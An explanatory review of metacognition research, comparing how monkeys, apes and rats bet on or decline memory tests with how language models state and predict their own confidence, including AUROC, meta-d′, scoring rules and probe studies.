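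A taste for risk is a real concern with macaques. In *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) note that rhesus macaques strongly prefer risky rewards to safe ones of similar average value, while most other animals avoid risk. They suspect that the experiments encourage this, because the stakes are tiny, the gambles follow each other quickly and the animal has to learn the odds by experience. Betting tasks for monkeys usually have all these features.

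In *Risky business*, Xu and Kralik (2014) increased the stakes and gave monkeys fewer trials per session, but the monkeys still preferred the risky option. They stopped preferring it when the safe option was worth more on average. If that holds in betting tasks, a preference for risk should determine a monkey's bet when the high and low bets are worth about the same on average, but it shouldn't make the monkey bet high when it is only guessing.

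In *Strategic and Graduated, Retrospective and Prospective Metacognitive Judgments by Monkeys*, monkeys could bet a small, medium or large number of tokens before or after a memory test. Their bets tended to maximise reward and minimise risk, and neither reaction time nor test difficulty could account for them. The bets also varied with the number of tokens the monkey needed to earn a reward on that trial. This is a sensible strategy, but it means that the size of a bet isn't a pure measure of confidence.

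### Monkeys that always made the same bet

Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, ran a much larger betting experiment, which mostly failed. They trained 17 capuchin monkeys and five rhesus macaques, and 18 of these went on to the tests. A monkey saw a picture, waited ten seconds and had to pick it out from four pictures, betting either before or after the wait. A high bet earned four pellets for a right answer and brought a 30-second timeout for a wrong one. A low bet earned two pellets or brought a ten-second timeout. Monkeys in the same laboratory had succeeded in an experiment with a similar design in 2005.

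In the second phase, 11 of the 16 remaining monkeys bet high on at least 90% of trials, and three others bet low on at least 90%. The researchers then added a set of red pointed shapes that were very hard to tell apart. The monkeys kept betting as before, even though their accuracy was 76% on ordinary clip art and only 28% on the shapes, barely better than guessing.

Compared with a low bet, a monkey that bets high gains two more pellets if it is right and loses 20 more seconds if it is wrong. If a monkey earns a pellet every ten seconds on average, those 20 seconds are also worth two pellets, so betting high is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The monkeys should have bet high on the clip art and low on the shapes.

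But a high bet always earns more food per trial on average, because a correct answer earns four pellets instead of two. The low bet's only advantage is the shorter timeout. A monkey that valued 30 seconds of its time at less than one pellet would do best to bet high even when guessing. Beran and Friedlein doubt that the monkeys were indifferent to timeouts, which have worked well for teaching monkeys in the pair's other experiments. They acknowledge, though, that the difference between two and four pellets may have been more noticeable than anything else in the task.

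They prefer the explanation that remembering a picture and placing a bet at the same time was too demanding. In the first phase, monkeys were slightly more accurate when only one bet was on offer, which fits this explanation, but the difference disappeared in the later phases.

Nala, a capuchin and one of the two monkeys that varied their bets, seems to have bet mainly according to when the betting screen appeared. In the second phase, she bet high on about 20% of trials when she bet straight away and about 95% when she bet after the wait. The size of the picture hardly mattered. The researchers thought her overall rate of 58% suggested some discernment, but that average can mislead because it combines immediate and delayed bets.

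This experiment suggests that monkeys find betting hard to learn, and that a monkey's failure to bet well is weak evidence that it can't monitor its memory. The experiment doesn't invalidate the positive results.

### Chimpanzees walking to the food

Beran, Perdue and colleagues (2015), in *Go When You Know*, found a kind of bet that needed no training. Three chimpanzees did a memory test on a computer, and food for right answers came out of a dispenser elsewhere after a delay. A chimpanzee lost the food if it wasn't at the dispenser in time. A sound signalled whether the answer was right, but it also came after a delay, so the chimpanzee could set off before hearing it.

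Before any feedback, the chimpanzees were more likely to set off for the dispenser after a correct answer than after an incorrect one. Walking after a wrong answer wasted some effort, while staying put after a right one risked losing the food. Rats that wait longer for a reward when they are confident make a similar bet with their time.

The chimpanzees walked after they had answered, so walking couldn't compete with answering. Nobody had taught them to walk to report confidence, which makes a trained habit less likely than in the token game. But animals often approach places where they expect food. If recognising a picture makes a chimpanzee expect food, it will set off more often after right answers without separately judging its memory. It could also have used the speed of its answer as a cue.

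### Sensitivity and how good the subject is at the task

AUROC is the simplest measure of how well bets or confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, but it tends to favour subjects that are better at the task.

Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose a subject has to say which of two stimuli it saw and has no bias towards either answer. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impressions the two stimuli leave, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in those impressions. A subject with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time. Even if both base their confidence on all the evidence behind their answers, their AUROCs will be about 0.66 and 0.80.

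Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence judgments if the subject used its evidence perfectly. Suppose a monkey with a d′ of 1 bets high on half its trials, and is right on 74% of its high bets and 64% of its low ones. If it used its evidence perfectly, it would be right on 79% and 59%, so its meta-d′ is below 1.

The monkey therefore bets high after 54% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones. A perfect bettor with a d′ of only about 0.5 would produce the same percentages, so the monkey's meta-d′ is about 0.5. Dividing this by the monkey's actual d′ gives a ratio of about one half. Two subjects with the same ratio use their evidence equally well, even if one is much better at the task.

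The correction depends on the signal detection model, which suits choices between two tones better than factual questions with thousands of possible answers. Liu and colleagues describe newer measures that rely less on the model's assumptions by calculating how much information confidence carries about whether an answer is right.

### What models say about their confidence

Steyvers and Peters review evidence that language models and people both tend to be overconfident and can reach similar sensitivity on the same task. They also say that models may be overconfident because developers train them to produce answers that people like, and people tend to dislike answers that express doubt.

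Researchers disagree about how good models' confidence judgments are. Liu and colleagues list several studies that found signs of metacognition and several others that concluded models were still far from judging their confidence well. They also cite work by Simhi and colleagues showing that many models, on many tasks, sometimes state falsehoods with high certainty. Steyvers and Peters point out that some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Researchers who use answer probabilities usually find higher sensitivity than those who ask the model how confident it is.

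Some of that gap may come from the rating scale. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, reports Dai's finding that asking models for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 substantially changes their measured sensitivity, because models tend to give round numbers.

For example, suppose a model internally estimates its chance of being right, and its estimates are 97%, 94% and 91% for three right answers and 92% and 88% for two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher estimate in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the model reports only multiples of ten, the right answers get 100, 90 and 90 and the wrong ones get 90 and 90. Four of the six pairs are now ties, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. On a scale from 0 to 20, the right answers would get 19, 19 and 18 and the wrong ones 18 and 18, which brings the AUROC back to 0.83.

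Gemma 4 31B is an extreme case, having rated nearly every answer exactly 100 in Kumaran's study. If half the answers were wrong, and the 2% or so of ratings below 100 all fell on wrong ones, the AUROC would still be only about 0.52. A score that low shows that the ratings are almost useless to a listener, but the model may still have better information inside it.

### Is a stated confidence a bet?

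A monkey that bets high on every trial loses tokens when it is wrong, while a model usually faces no penalty for claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Steyvers and Peters note that apparent overconfidence can be the best strategy under some reward schemes. If training rewarded a model for sounding sure, its high confidence reports may reflect that reward more than its chance of being right.

Scoring a confidence report can turn it into something like a bet, but some scoring rules reward overstating confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of c. If it gains c points for a right answer and loses c for a wrong one, its expected score is 0.7c − 0.3c = 0.4c, so it does best by claiming 100%.

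A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A common example deducts (1 − c)² points for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
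| 100% | 0.30 |

The monkeys' token game is a cruder version of the same idea, because the better bet depends only on whether the monkey's chance of being right is above two thirds.

A model given a rule like this in a prompt has nothing to lose, because the points are only text, whereas a monkey eats what it wins. The model may still respond to the points, as GPT-4o partly did when Kumaran and colleagues gave it a confidence threshold, but this tests how well it follows instructions about its confidence. During training, however, the score changes the model. Steyvers and Peters cite work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who trained models with a reward for conveying their uncertainty accurately to a listener, which made the models' stated confidence more sensitive.

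Cacioli tested 20 models on six sets of tasks. In five of the sets, each model answered a question, then said whether it would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on being right. The bet had no stated stake or odds, so it was another way of asking whether the model was confident. On six deliberately misleading questions, 17 of the models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet that each was right.

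Cacioli's main measure is the difference between how often a model withdraws wrong answers and how often it withdraws right ones. Five models, including four of Google's Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, so they scored about zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were right. Eight models had an average difference of at least 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39.

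These averages are less reliable than they look, because each model took the tests only once and good models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its best result, a difference of 93 points, on a set of 88 questions, but it got 97.7% of them right and so made only two mistakes. A difference of 93 points would result from withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. If the model had kept one of the wrong answers, the difference would have fallen to 43 points.

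The sixth set of tasks did have payoffs. Before answering, a model could choose to answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli concludes that they monitored their answers, since they selectively withdrew wrong ones in the other tasks, but didn't use that monitoring to regulate what they did before answering.

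The payoffs gave the models little reason to take hints. Even a hint that guaranteed the right answer would be worth taking only if the model's chance of being right without it was below 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91 out of 1. It would have scored only about 0.96 if it had taken hints on exactly the questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong, and every hint had led to the right answer.

Across all the models, Cacioli found almost no relationship between how selectively a model withdrew its answers and how often it answered directly (correlation 0.17, confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). But selective withdrawal measures sensitivity, while the rate of direct answers mostly measures willingness to take a risk. The two could be unrelated even if both depended on the same confidence signal, just as two monkeys with equally good memories can differ in their willingness to gamble.

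A closer equivalent to the monkeys' task would be to ask a model for its confidence in an answer and then offer it bets on that answer at different odds. If it says 80%, it should accept a bet that is worth taking when the chance of being right is above 70%, and turn down one that is worth taking only above 90%.

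## Visible cues and private states

A monkey can bet well on its memory, or a model can state sensible confidence, using only information an onlooker also has. Hampton illustrates this with two questions people might ask a psychologist. A colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. She has to search her memory to find out, and nobody else can do that for her. A friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. She can say yes without searching her memory, because she is an expert and six-year-olds tend to ask easy questions. Her friend knows this too, so his prediction is about as good as hers.

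The psychologist uses a private state to answer her colleague and public cues to answer her friend. The example also suggests a test in which someone else predicts how the subject will do, using everything an onlooker can see. If the subject's own predictions are no better than the onlooker's, they give no evidence of access to a private state. This test is hard to arrange with monkeys but fairly easy with language models.

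### What an onlooker could see

Some public cues are in the test itself, such as the pitch of a tone, the similarity of two pictures or the length of a delay. Others come from the animal's behaviour, such as responding slowly or wavering between the options, which the animal could learn often goes with failure. Hampton also counts response competition as a public explanation, because an animal that opts out by default doesn't need to consult a private state.

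He rated several experiments by which of these explanations they left open.

| Experiment | Cues in the test | The animal's own behaviour | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and pixel-density tests | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys remembering a list of shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats judging noises | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
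| Monkeys betting after they answer | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys deciding before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Hampton gives the best ratings to the last experiment, which is his own. He notes that a monkey could still recognise from its posture or general arousal whether it had been paying attention. But the monkeys also declined tests when there had been no picture to remember. Posture could explain that only if seeing a picture was what put them in the attentive state.

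The list experiment shows how hard it is to rule out an animal's own behaviour as a cue. Two monkeys, Abel and Baker, saw four shapes one after another and then had to judge whether another shape had been among them. Monkeys tend to remember the first and last items of a list best, and Abel and Baker declined to answer more often when the shape came from the middle. Nothing on the screen indicated the shape's position in the list, so they couldn't have used a cue in the test.

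However, both monkeys declined most often when the shape had not been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did badly on those trials, but Baker usually got them right. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to respond to unfamiliar shapes. If so, Baker may have been declining whenever he was slow, even when slowness didn't mean he was about to make a mistake.

### Whether wavering counts

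Hampton has often seen monkeys look back and forth between pictures before choosing one. Like Natua's hesitation between the paddles, this doesn't have to mean the animal knows it is unsure. A monkey that declined whenever it looked back and forth would be using a cue that anyone watching could use.

However, Ferrigno and colleagues cite evidence that people also use their response times to judge how confident they are. They consider it unfair to require animal researchers to rule out strategies that researchers studying people accept as part of metacognition.

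A monkey that notices itself wavering and declines the test is monitoring its performance and acting on the result. This meets Hampton's broad definition of metacognition, but it isn't evidence that the monkey has access to a private state. To look for such access, experimenters could film the animal and compare trials with the same response time and amount of wavering. If the animal still declined mainly the tests it would have failed, it must have been using something other than these two cues.

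Filming a monkey wouldn't completely separate public cues from private states. The monkey may feel an urge to switch pictures before its eyes or hands move, and no camera would record that. This private urge would still be a fact about the monkey's next action, not about its memory.

### Seven explanations for asking to see the answer

Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, compared memory monitoring with six other explanations. The monkeys could either take a computerised memory test immediately or see the answer again first. A monkey that monitors its memory should choose to see the answer again when it has forgotten it, but the other explanations could also account for this behaviour.

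| Explanation | Why the monkey asks to see the answer |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cue association | It has learned to ask when it notices itself hesitating |
| Rote response learning | It has learned that asking pays off on certain kinds of trial |
| Expectancy violation | Something unexpected happened, which makes it look again |
| Response competition | No answer attracts it strongly, so it asks by default |
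| Generalised search strategy | It searches whenever it has nothing definite to go for |
| Postural mediation | It normally keeps its body turned towards the right answer, and this time it hasn't |
| Memory monitoring | Its memory of the answer is weak |

Hampton describes cases of postural mediation in early memory experiments. An animal saw a light above one of several doors and had to wait before choosing a door. Some animals solved the problem by facing the correct door throughout the wait.

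Basile and colleagues found repeated support for memory monitoring and none for the other six explanations. The monkeys asked to see the answer more often when their memory was poor, whether the experimenters had made it poor or it had varied naturally from trial to trial. The natural variation is especially helpful because if two trials have the same set-up and the monkey asks only on the one it has forgotten, neither a rule about kinds of trial nor a surprising event explains the difference. Basile and colleagues also found limited evidence that monkeys monitored how easily a memory came to them.

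In a 2009 review, Hampton thought that public cues might explain most or all of the results in animals. But Hampton (2019) concluded that metacognition in monkeys is "sometimes introspective", citing this experiment among others.

With public cues ruled out, Crystal and Foote would still want evidence of a second representation in addition to the weak memory.

### Disrupting a memory with a magnetic pulse

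A more direct way to separate memory from public cues is to disrupt the memory and leave the test unchanged. Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues (2009) tried this with one rhesus monkey in *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain*. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts activity in the brain underneath.

The monkey had to remember pictures shown on one side of its field of view. A picture on the left goes first to the right half of the brain, and a picture on the right goes first to the left half, so the experimenters knew which half processed each picture first. When they disrupted that half, the monkey recognised fewer pictures and used the uncertain response more often than in the control conditions.

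Nothing in the pictures or the test showed the monkey that its memory had been damaged, but the stimulation could have. Each pulse clicks and taps the scalp, and a monkey could learn to opt out after feeling one. The best control is therefore a pulse to the other half of the brain, which should sound and feel much the same but harm the memory less. If the monkey opts out more only when the pulse reaches the half that processed the picture, the click can't be the reason.

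The title claims that the monkey "knows he is uncertain", which goes further than this. A damaged memory also weakens the tendency to give a primary response, so both response competition and Crystal and Foote's fading-trace account predict more opting out. Because the result comes from a single monkey, it is hard to say how general it is.

### Metacognitive illusions

In a metacognitive illusion, something changes a subject's confidence without changing its performance. Ferrigno and colleagues cite a human example from Rhodes and Castel, who showed people words to memorise, some in large print and some in small. People were more confident that they would remember the large words, but they remembered both sizes equally well. Rhodes and Castel later found a similar illusion with the loudness of spoken words.

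The monkeys that bet more on black pictures than on light grey ones seem to have had the same kind of illusion. They had trained on dark grey drawings, and the researchers then made half of the drawings darker and half lighter. The effect on betting was small but remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The monkeys also bet high more often on complex and unusual pictures, even when the researchers counted only correct answers and adjusted for response time.

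Psychologists use illusions like these to choose between two accounts of human confidence. On the direct access account, people consult the memory itself. On the inferential account, they estimate its strength from cues that usually go with a good memory, such as how clearly they saw the word or how quickly it comes to mind. Direct access alone can't explain the print-size illusion, because memories of large words were no stronger than those of small words.

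Some cues are public, such as print size, but others are mostly private, such as how easily a name comes to mind, although a long pause may reveal that. A person who judges her memory by how easily the name comes is making an inference, but she is using information that her listener lacks.

The contrast illusion therefore shows that the monkeys' bets depended partly on a public cue, but contrast can't have been the only cue they used. Contrast didn't affect accuracy, so a monkey that bet by contrast alone would have bet high equally often on right and wrong answers, but monkeys doing this task generally bet high more often when they were right. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that people have the same sort of illusion and can still monitor themselves directly, for example by asking themselves what they were just thinking.

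The University of Rochester's *Monkey sees. . . monkey knows?* reports that the illusion led scientists to believe that metacognition could have an evolutionary basis. The illusion lends this some support, because many different methods would make monkeys and people more confident when they are right, but fewer would lead them to make the same mistake. However, animals tend to notice and remember things that stand out, so the two species could also have learned the same rule of thumb separately.

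### Whether a model predicts its own mistakes best

A question's topic, length and rarity are public cues to a language model's chance of answering correctly. Ackerman adjusted for several such features statistically, but this adjustment covers only the features a researcher thinks to measure. Another system that predicts the model's mistakes from the same question can also account for features nobody thought of.

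"Private" has a slightly different meaning for language models, because researchers can in principle read every number inside an open model. A model's information about its own chances of answering correctly is private if another system can't get it from the question alone.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early comparison by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained on its own past behaviour predicted its hypothetical choices better than other models did. The advantage was often limited to simple settings and didn't reliably extend to tasks unlike those in training. Success at this task also doesn't show that a model can predict its own mistakes, because it may be able to predict what it would say without being able to tell whether that is right.

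In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to judge whether answers to multiple-choice exam questions were right, including their own and each other's. Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. In another version of the comparison, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. The researchers concluded that a model has little special knowledge of whether its own answers are right.

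But a strong student can mark a weaker student's exam better than the weaker student can, even if the weaker one knows which answers they guessed. In this made-up example, the scores are AUROCs for two models predicting each other's mistakes.

| | Predicting A's mistakes | Predicting B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.90 |

B is the better predictor in both columns, but its lead is 0.12 when they predict B's mistakes and only 0.04 when they predict A's. If B were simply the better judge, its lead should be about the same in both columns. The difference suggests that at least one of the models has an advantage when predicting itself, although it doesn't show which one.

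### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues compared models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal activations. They had a model answer a set of questions and recorded which answers were correct. They trained one probe to predict whether each answer was correct, using the model's own activations as it processed the question. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from the activations of other models processing the same question. If the model has private information about whether it will answer correctly, the probe trained on its own activations should be the most accurate.

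The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. On the full sets, a probe trained on a model's own activations generally predicted that model's mistakes no better than the best probe trained on an outside source. Gemma 2's own probe had a small advantage on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' mistakes, so it probably just represented the questions better.

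The researchers suspected that this comparison hid some private information because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Llama would be right would therefore also be correct about Qwen roughly 80% of the time, without any information about Qwen.

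The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own probe now did better in all nine factual comparisons but still had no advantage in maths. The researchers suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model can retrieve from memory, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can read. In Hampton's example, a maths problem would be more like the six-year-old's question than the title of Skinner's book.

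But the advantage on factual questions is very small. The table gives approximate AUROCs for HotpotQA, one of the factual sets, from a version of the analysis that added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, as another outsider. These values are calculated from the differences and percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report.

| Model | All questions: own probe | All questions: best outside probe | Disagreements: own probe | Disagreements: best outside probe |
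|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On the disagreements, Gemma's own probe did no better than chance. It beat the outside probe only because the outside probe scored slightly below chance.

An outside probe might do so badly because it picks up on how likely its own source model is to be right. That signal usually helps, since the models tend to agree, but on these questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so the signal is misleading. The gap therefore reflects both any useful information in the model's own activations and the misleading information in the other model's. It is still evidence that some of these models carry information specific to their own chances of being right, but it probably makes that information look more useful than it is.

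These scores are averages over several layers of each model, including early ones where a model's own probe had no advantage. At the best layers, the gap was usually larger, reaching 0.08 for Gemma on another factual set. The researchers also found that the names and nouns in a question accounted for much of what the probes could predict about factual answers. Probes seem to learn a lot from how familiar the subject is, and a subject familiar to one model is often familiar to others.

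A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers. To pass a test like the one Hampton's example suggests, a model would have to use such information itself when it abstains or states its confidence, and judge its own answers better than an outsider of similar ability could.

### Good calibration from public cues

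Good calibration doesn't require private information. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions about films right, and 30 of 100 about medieval trade. If it states 80% confidence in every answer about films and 30% in every answer about trade, its confidence matches its accuracy on both topics, even though that confidence depends only on the topic of the question.

The model's calibration is perfect. Its AUROC over all 200 questions is about 0.75, because most of its right answers are about films and most of its wrong ones are about trade. But anyone who had seen its earlier results could have stated the same confidence from the topic alone. Within each topic, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5.

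A badly overconfident model could pass the test that this model fails. Within a single topic, it would only have to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and separate the two better than an outsider of similar ability could from the questions.

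## Transfer to new tasks

A model that bases its confidence only on a question's topic is relying on its past results, so it would have no basis for setting its confidence on a new topic. An animal that has only learned which stimuli to avoid would have the same problem with new stimuli. If Natua pressed the third paddle because tones near 2,100 Hz had often gone unrewarded, that habit would not help him in a task with pictures. He could use the paddle sensibly from the first hard picture if he pressed it because he was unsure.

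Transfer can't rule out every simpler explanation. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, notes that an animal could learn to decline whenever it hesitates. Hesitation is associated with mistakes in most tasks, so this habit would also transfer to new tasks.

The associative models can also predict immediate transfer. Experimenters often train the animal on the new task before adding the opt-out response. By then, the animal has learned how much reward each primary response brings on easy and hard stimuli, and it knows from the old task how much reward opting out brings. An animal like the one in Jozefowiez and colleagues' model could compare these values the first time the option appeared in the new task.

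### From perception to memory

Kornell, Son and Terrace reported the best-known transfer experiment in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, a 2006 working paper published in a journal in 2007. After rhesus monkeys had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, the researchers gave them the memory task from the first section, in which a monkey picks out the one picture of nine that it has seen before. The monkeys' bets immediately tracked their accuracy.

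The transfer of betting to memory tasks is harder for the associative models to explain than the transfer of an opt-out response, because the monkeys had never bet on a memory and so had not learned what reward a high bet brings when a memory is weak. But the monkeys bet after answering in both kinds of task, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could have kept doing so.

In a separate experiment, Kornell and colleagues let monkeys ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. The monkeys did ask, but they had to learn to, so the result is better evidence about how monkeys seek information than about transfer.

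Brown changed the task in smaller steps. Twelve monkeys first learned to find a target of a certain size among three distractors, and then to decline hard trials for a small, guaranteed reward. In the next three tasks, the target differed in brightness, arc length or rotation. The monkeys then took a memory test with the decline response on the same screen, and finally one that they had to accept or decline before it appeared, as in Hampton's experiment.

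In the final task, the monkeys' use of the decline response still varied with difficulty. Brown calls the results "provisional evidence" that monkeys may use a private cue, such as uncertainty, in many tasks. That description seems about right, because the monkeys trained on each new perceptual task before the decline response became available, so the associative explanation applies to those steps. Six of the twelve monkeys had also taken part in an earlier experiment with a decline response.

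Some evidence also suggests that monkeys don't use one general signal. Subias and colleagues describe evidence that monkeys judge their performance more consistently within a task than between tasks, and suggest that their metacognition might be specific to each domain. Even a complete failure to transfer would be weak evidence that an animal can't monitor itself, because animals often fail to transfer skills they clearly have. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes a capuchin that solved a puzzle with a trap in it, but couldn't solve it once the experimenters turned the trap around.

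### Changing what the monkey remembers

Templer and Hampton kept the same task and changed how well the monkeys could remember. Templer's 2009 master's thesis, *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, contains an earlier version of the study and describes each test in detail.

An experimenter hid two raisins under one of four cups while a monkey watched. After a delay during which a screen blocked its view, the monkey could lift one cup. On two thirds of the trials, it could instead slide open a panel that always hid one raisin. The panel therefore gave more raisins on average whenever the monkey's chance of choosing the right cup was below 50%, as it was when guessing, which had a 25% chance of success. The experimenters adjusted the delay for each of the six monkeys so that each sometimes forgot where the raisins were.

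The monkeys were right on 80% of chosen tests and 61% of forced tests. In the first session that mixed the two, the figures were already 82% and 67%, but the monkeys had just had 20 training sessions with the panel.

The advantage could also have a simpler cause, the location of the raisins. The monkeys did better when the raisins were under one of the two nearer cups, and declined more often when the raisins were under one of the farther ones. When Templer analysed near and far cups separately, neither group showed a reliable difference between chosen and forced tests. The monkeys could have been declining based on where the raisins were, which any observer could see. Three further tests were meant to rule this out.

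On a third of the trials, the experimenter hid nothing under the cups. The monkeys declined 96% of these tests, compared with 31% of normal ones, and the difference was already clear in the first session. Two monkeys never took one of these tests, so they can't have learned from failing them. Templer argues that monkeys that declined only when a far cup held the raisins would have treated these trials like normal ones. But a monkey that took the test only after seeing raisins go under a near cup would have declined every trial without raisins.

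**Shorter and longer delays.** The monkeys declined less than 1% of tests after a 3-second delay and 91% after a 96-second delay. On forced tests, their accuracy was 92% after 3 seconds and 29% after 96 seconds. Templer doesn't report the first session separately, and the monkeys could have learned to respond to the delay itself across 20 sessions.

A better measure is whether a monkey did better on the few tests it chose to take after 96 seconds than on tests it was forced to take. The thesis reports a significant advantage for two of the six monkeys. Its statistics imply that one of them chose nine tests and got them all right, compared with 15 of 40 forced tests, which is impressive. The other chose only one test and got it right, compared with 4 of 40 forced tests. If one of those 41 tests were picked at random, there would be a 12% chance of picking one of the 5 this monkey got right,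 so its result isn't good evidence of an advantage.

A monkey that declined whenever something odd happened would pass both of the previous tests. So the experimenters sometimes lifted the cup a second time to show the raisins, which was odd but should have improved the monkey's memory. They also used longer delays than before, to leave room for improvement.

| Monkey | Declined after one look | Declined after two looks | p-value for the difference in accuracy |
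|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 40% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 58% | 23% | 0.041 |
| 3 | 44% | 38% | 0.050 |
| 4 | 53% | 8% | 0.085 |
| 5 | 50% | 48% | 0.143 |
| 6 | 66% | 40% | 0.465 |

All six monkeys declined less often after two looks, so they weren't simply declining odd trials. The link to memory is less clear. Monkey 6 declined far fewer tests without a reliable change in accuracy, while monkey 3 may have improved but declined almost as often as before. (The thesis counts monkey 4 among those that improved significantly, despite the p-value in its own table.)

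Templer and Hampton conclude that the monkeys used the decline response flexibly and based it on "a private assessment of memory". The evidence for flexibility is good, since no single rule about cups, delays or odd events easily explains all three tests. The evidence for a private assessment is weaker. The panel was available at the same time as the cups, so a second look at the raisins may just have made the monkey more eager to reach for the right cup. Crystal and Foote's fading-trace model also predicts all these changes, because in that model a weaker memory always leads to more declining.

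Templer and colleagues later reported that rats' use of the decline response also carried over between versions of the test in which a rat digs for cereal in scented sand. All the versions involved matching smells, so this is a much smaller change than moving from perception to memory.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Researchers can also train language models to give a confidence response in one domain and then test them in another. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten fairly small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. The models learned to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it.

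The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with 4 and 10 options, which made five sets. The researchers reserved whole categories for testing. For example, a model trained on other medical categories might be tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

Each model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. The researchers trained a probe, along with a small set of extra weights in the model, to predict this number. They then compared the predictions with the model's actual accuracy and with its output consistency, which is how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, whether or not that option is right. If H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options, output consistency is

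1 − H/log M.

| How the model spreads its probability over four options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The two measures differ in the second row, where a model that tracks only its consistency will be as confident as in the first.

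Before training, the models' verbal confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-out categories was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from the change of method, since the researchers used numbers the models wrote before training and the output of a trained probe afterward. The baseline also put chat models at a disadvantage, because they received the questions as raw text without their usual formatting.

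Whether the models' predictions tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the new questions were to the training questions. In arithmetic, the held-out category was easy multiplication, which is close to the easy additions and harder multiplications in training. The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy in this category and 0.84 with its consistency. On the held-out medical subjects, the correlations were 0.81 for accuracy and 0.94 for consistency. The model was badly overconfident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

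The researchers then tested every trained model on all five sets. Models trained on arithmetic still tracked accuracy more closely than consistency when the number of options changed between 4 and 10, but they tracked consistency more closely on academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency more closely on every set. The same pattern held for individual questions. The less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the predictions were to consistency.

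Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The probe was therefore not just relying on the answer probabilities from the model's final layer.

Yax and colleagues call accuracy tracking a third-person form of metacognition, because the model learns which kinds of question it does well on, as an observer could. They call consistency tracking first-person, because it depends on the model's own state. The results fit the logic of the animal experiments well, because the signal about the model's own state transferred to new tasks, while what the model had learned about particular kinds of question did not.

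But consistency measures how far one answer stands out from the others, so it is closely related to response competition. The models' overconfidence also resembles that of the monkey that judged pixel density with delayed feedback and often failed to notice when it was confidently wrong. The researchers think a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, since it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

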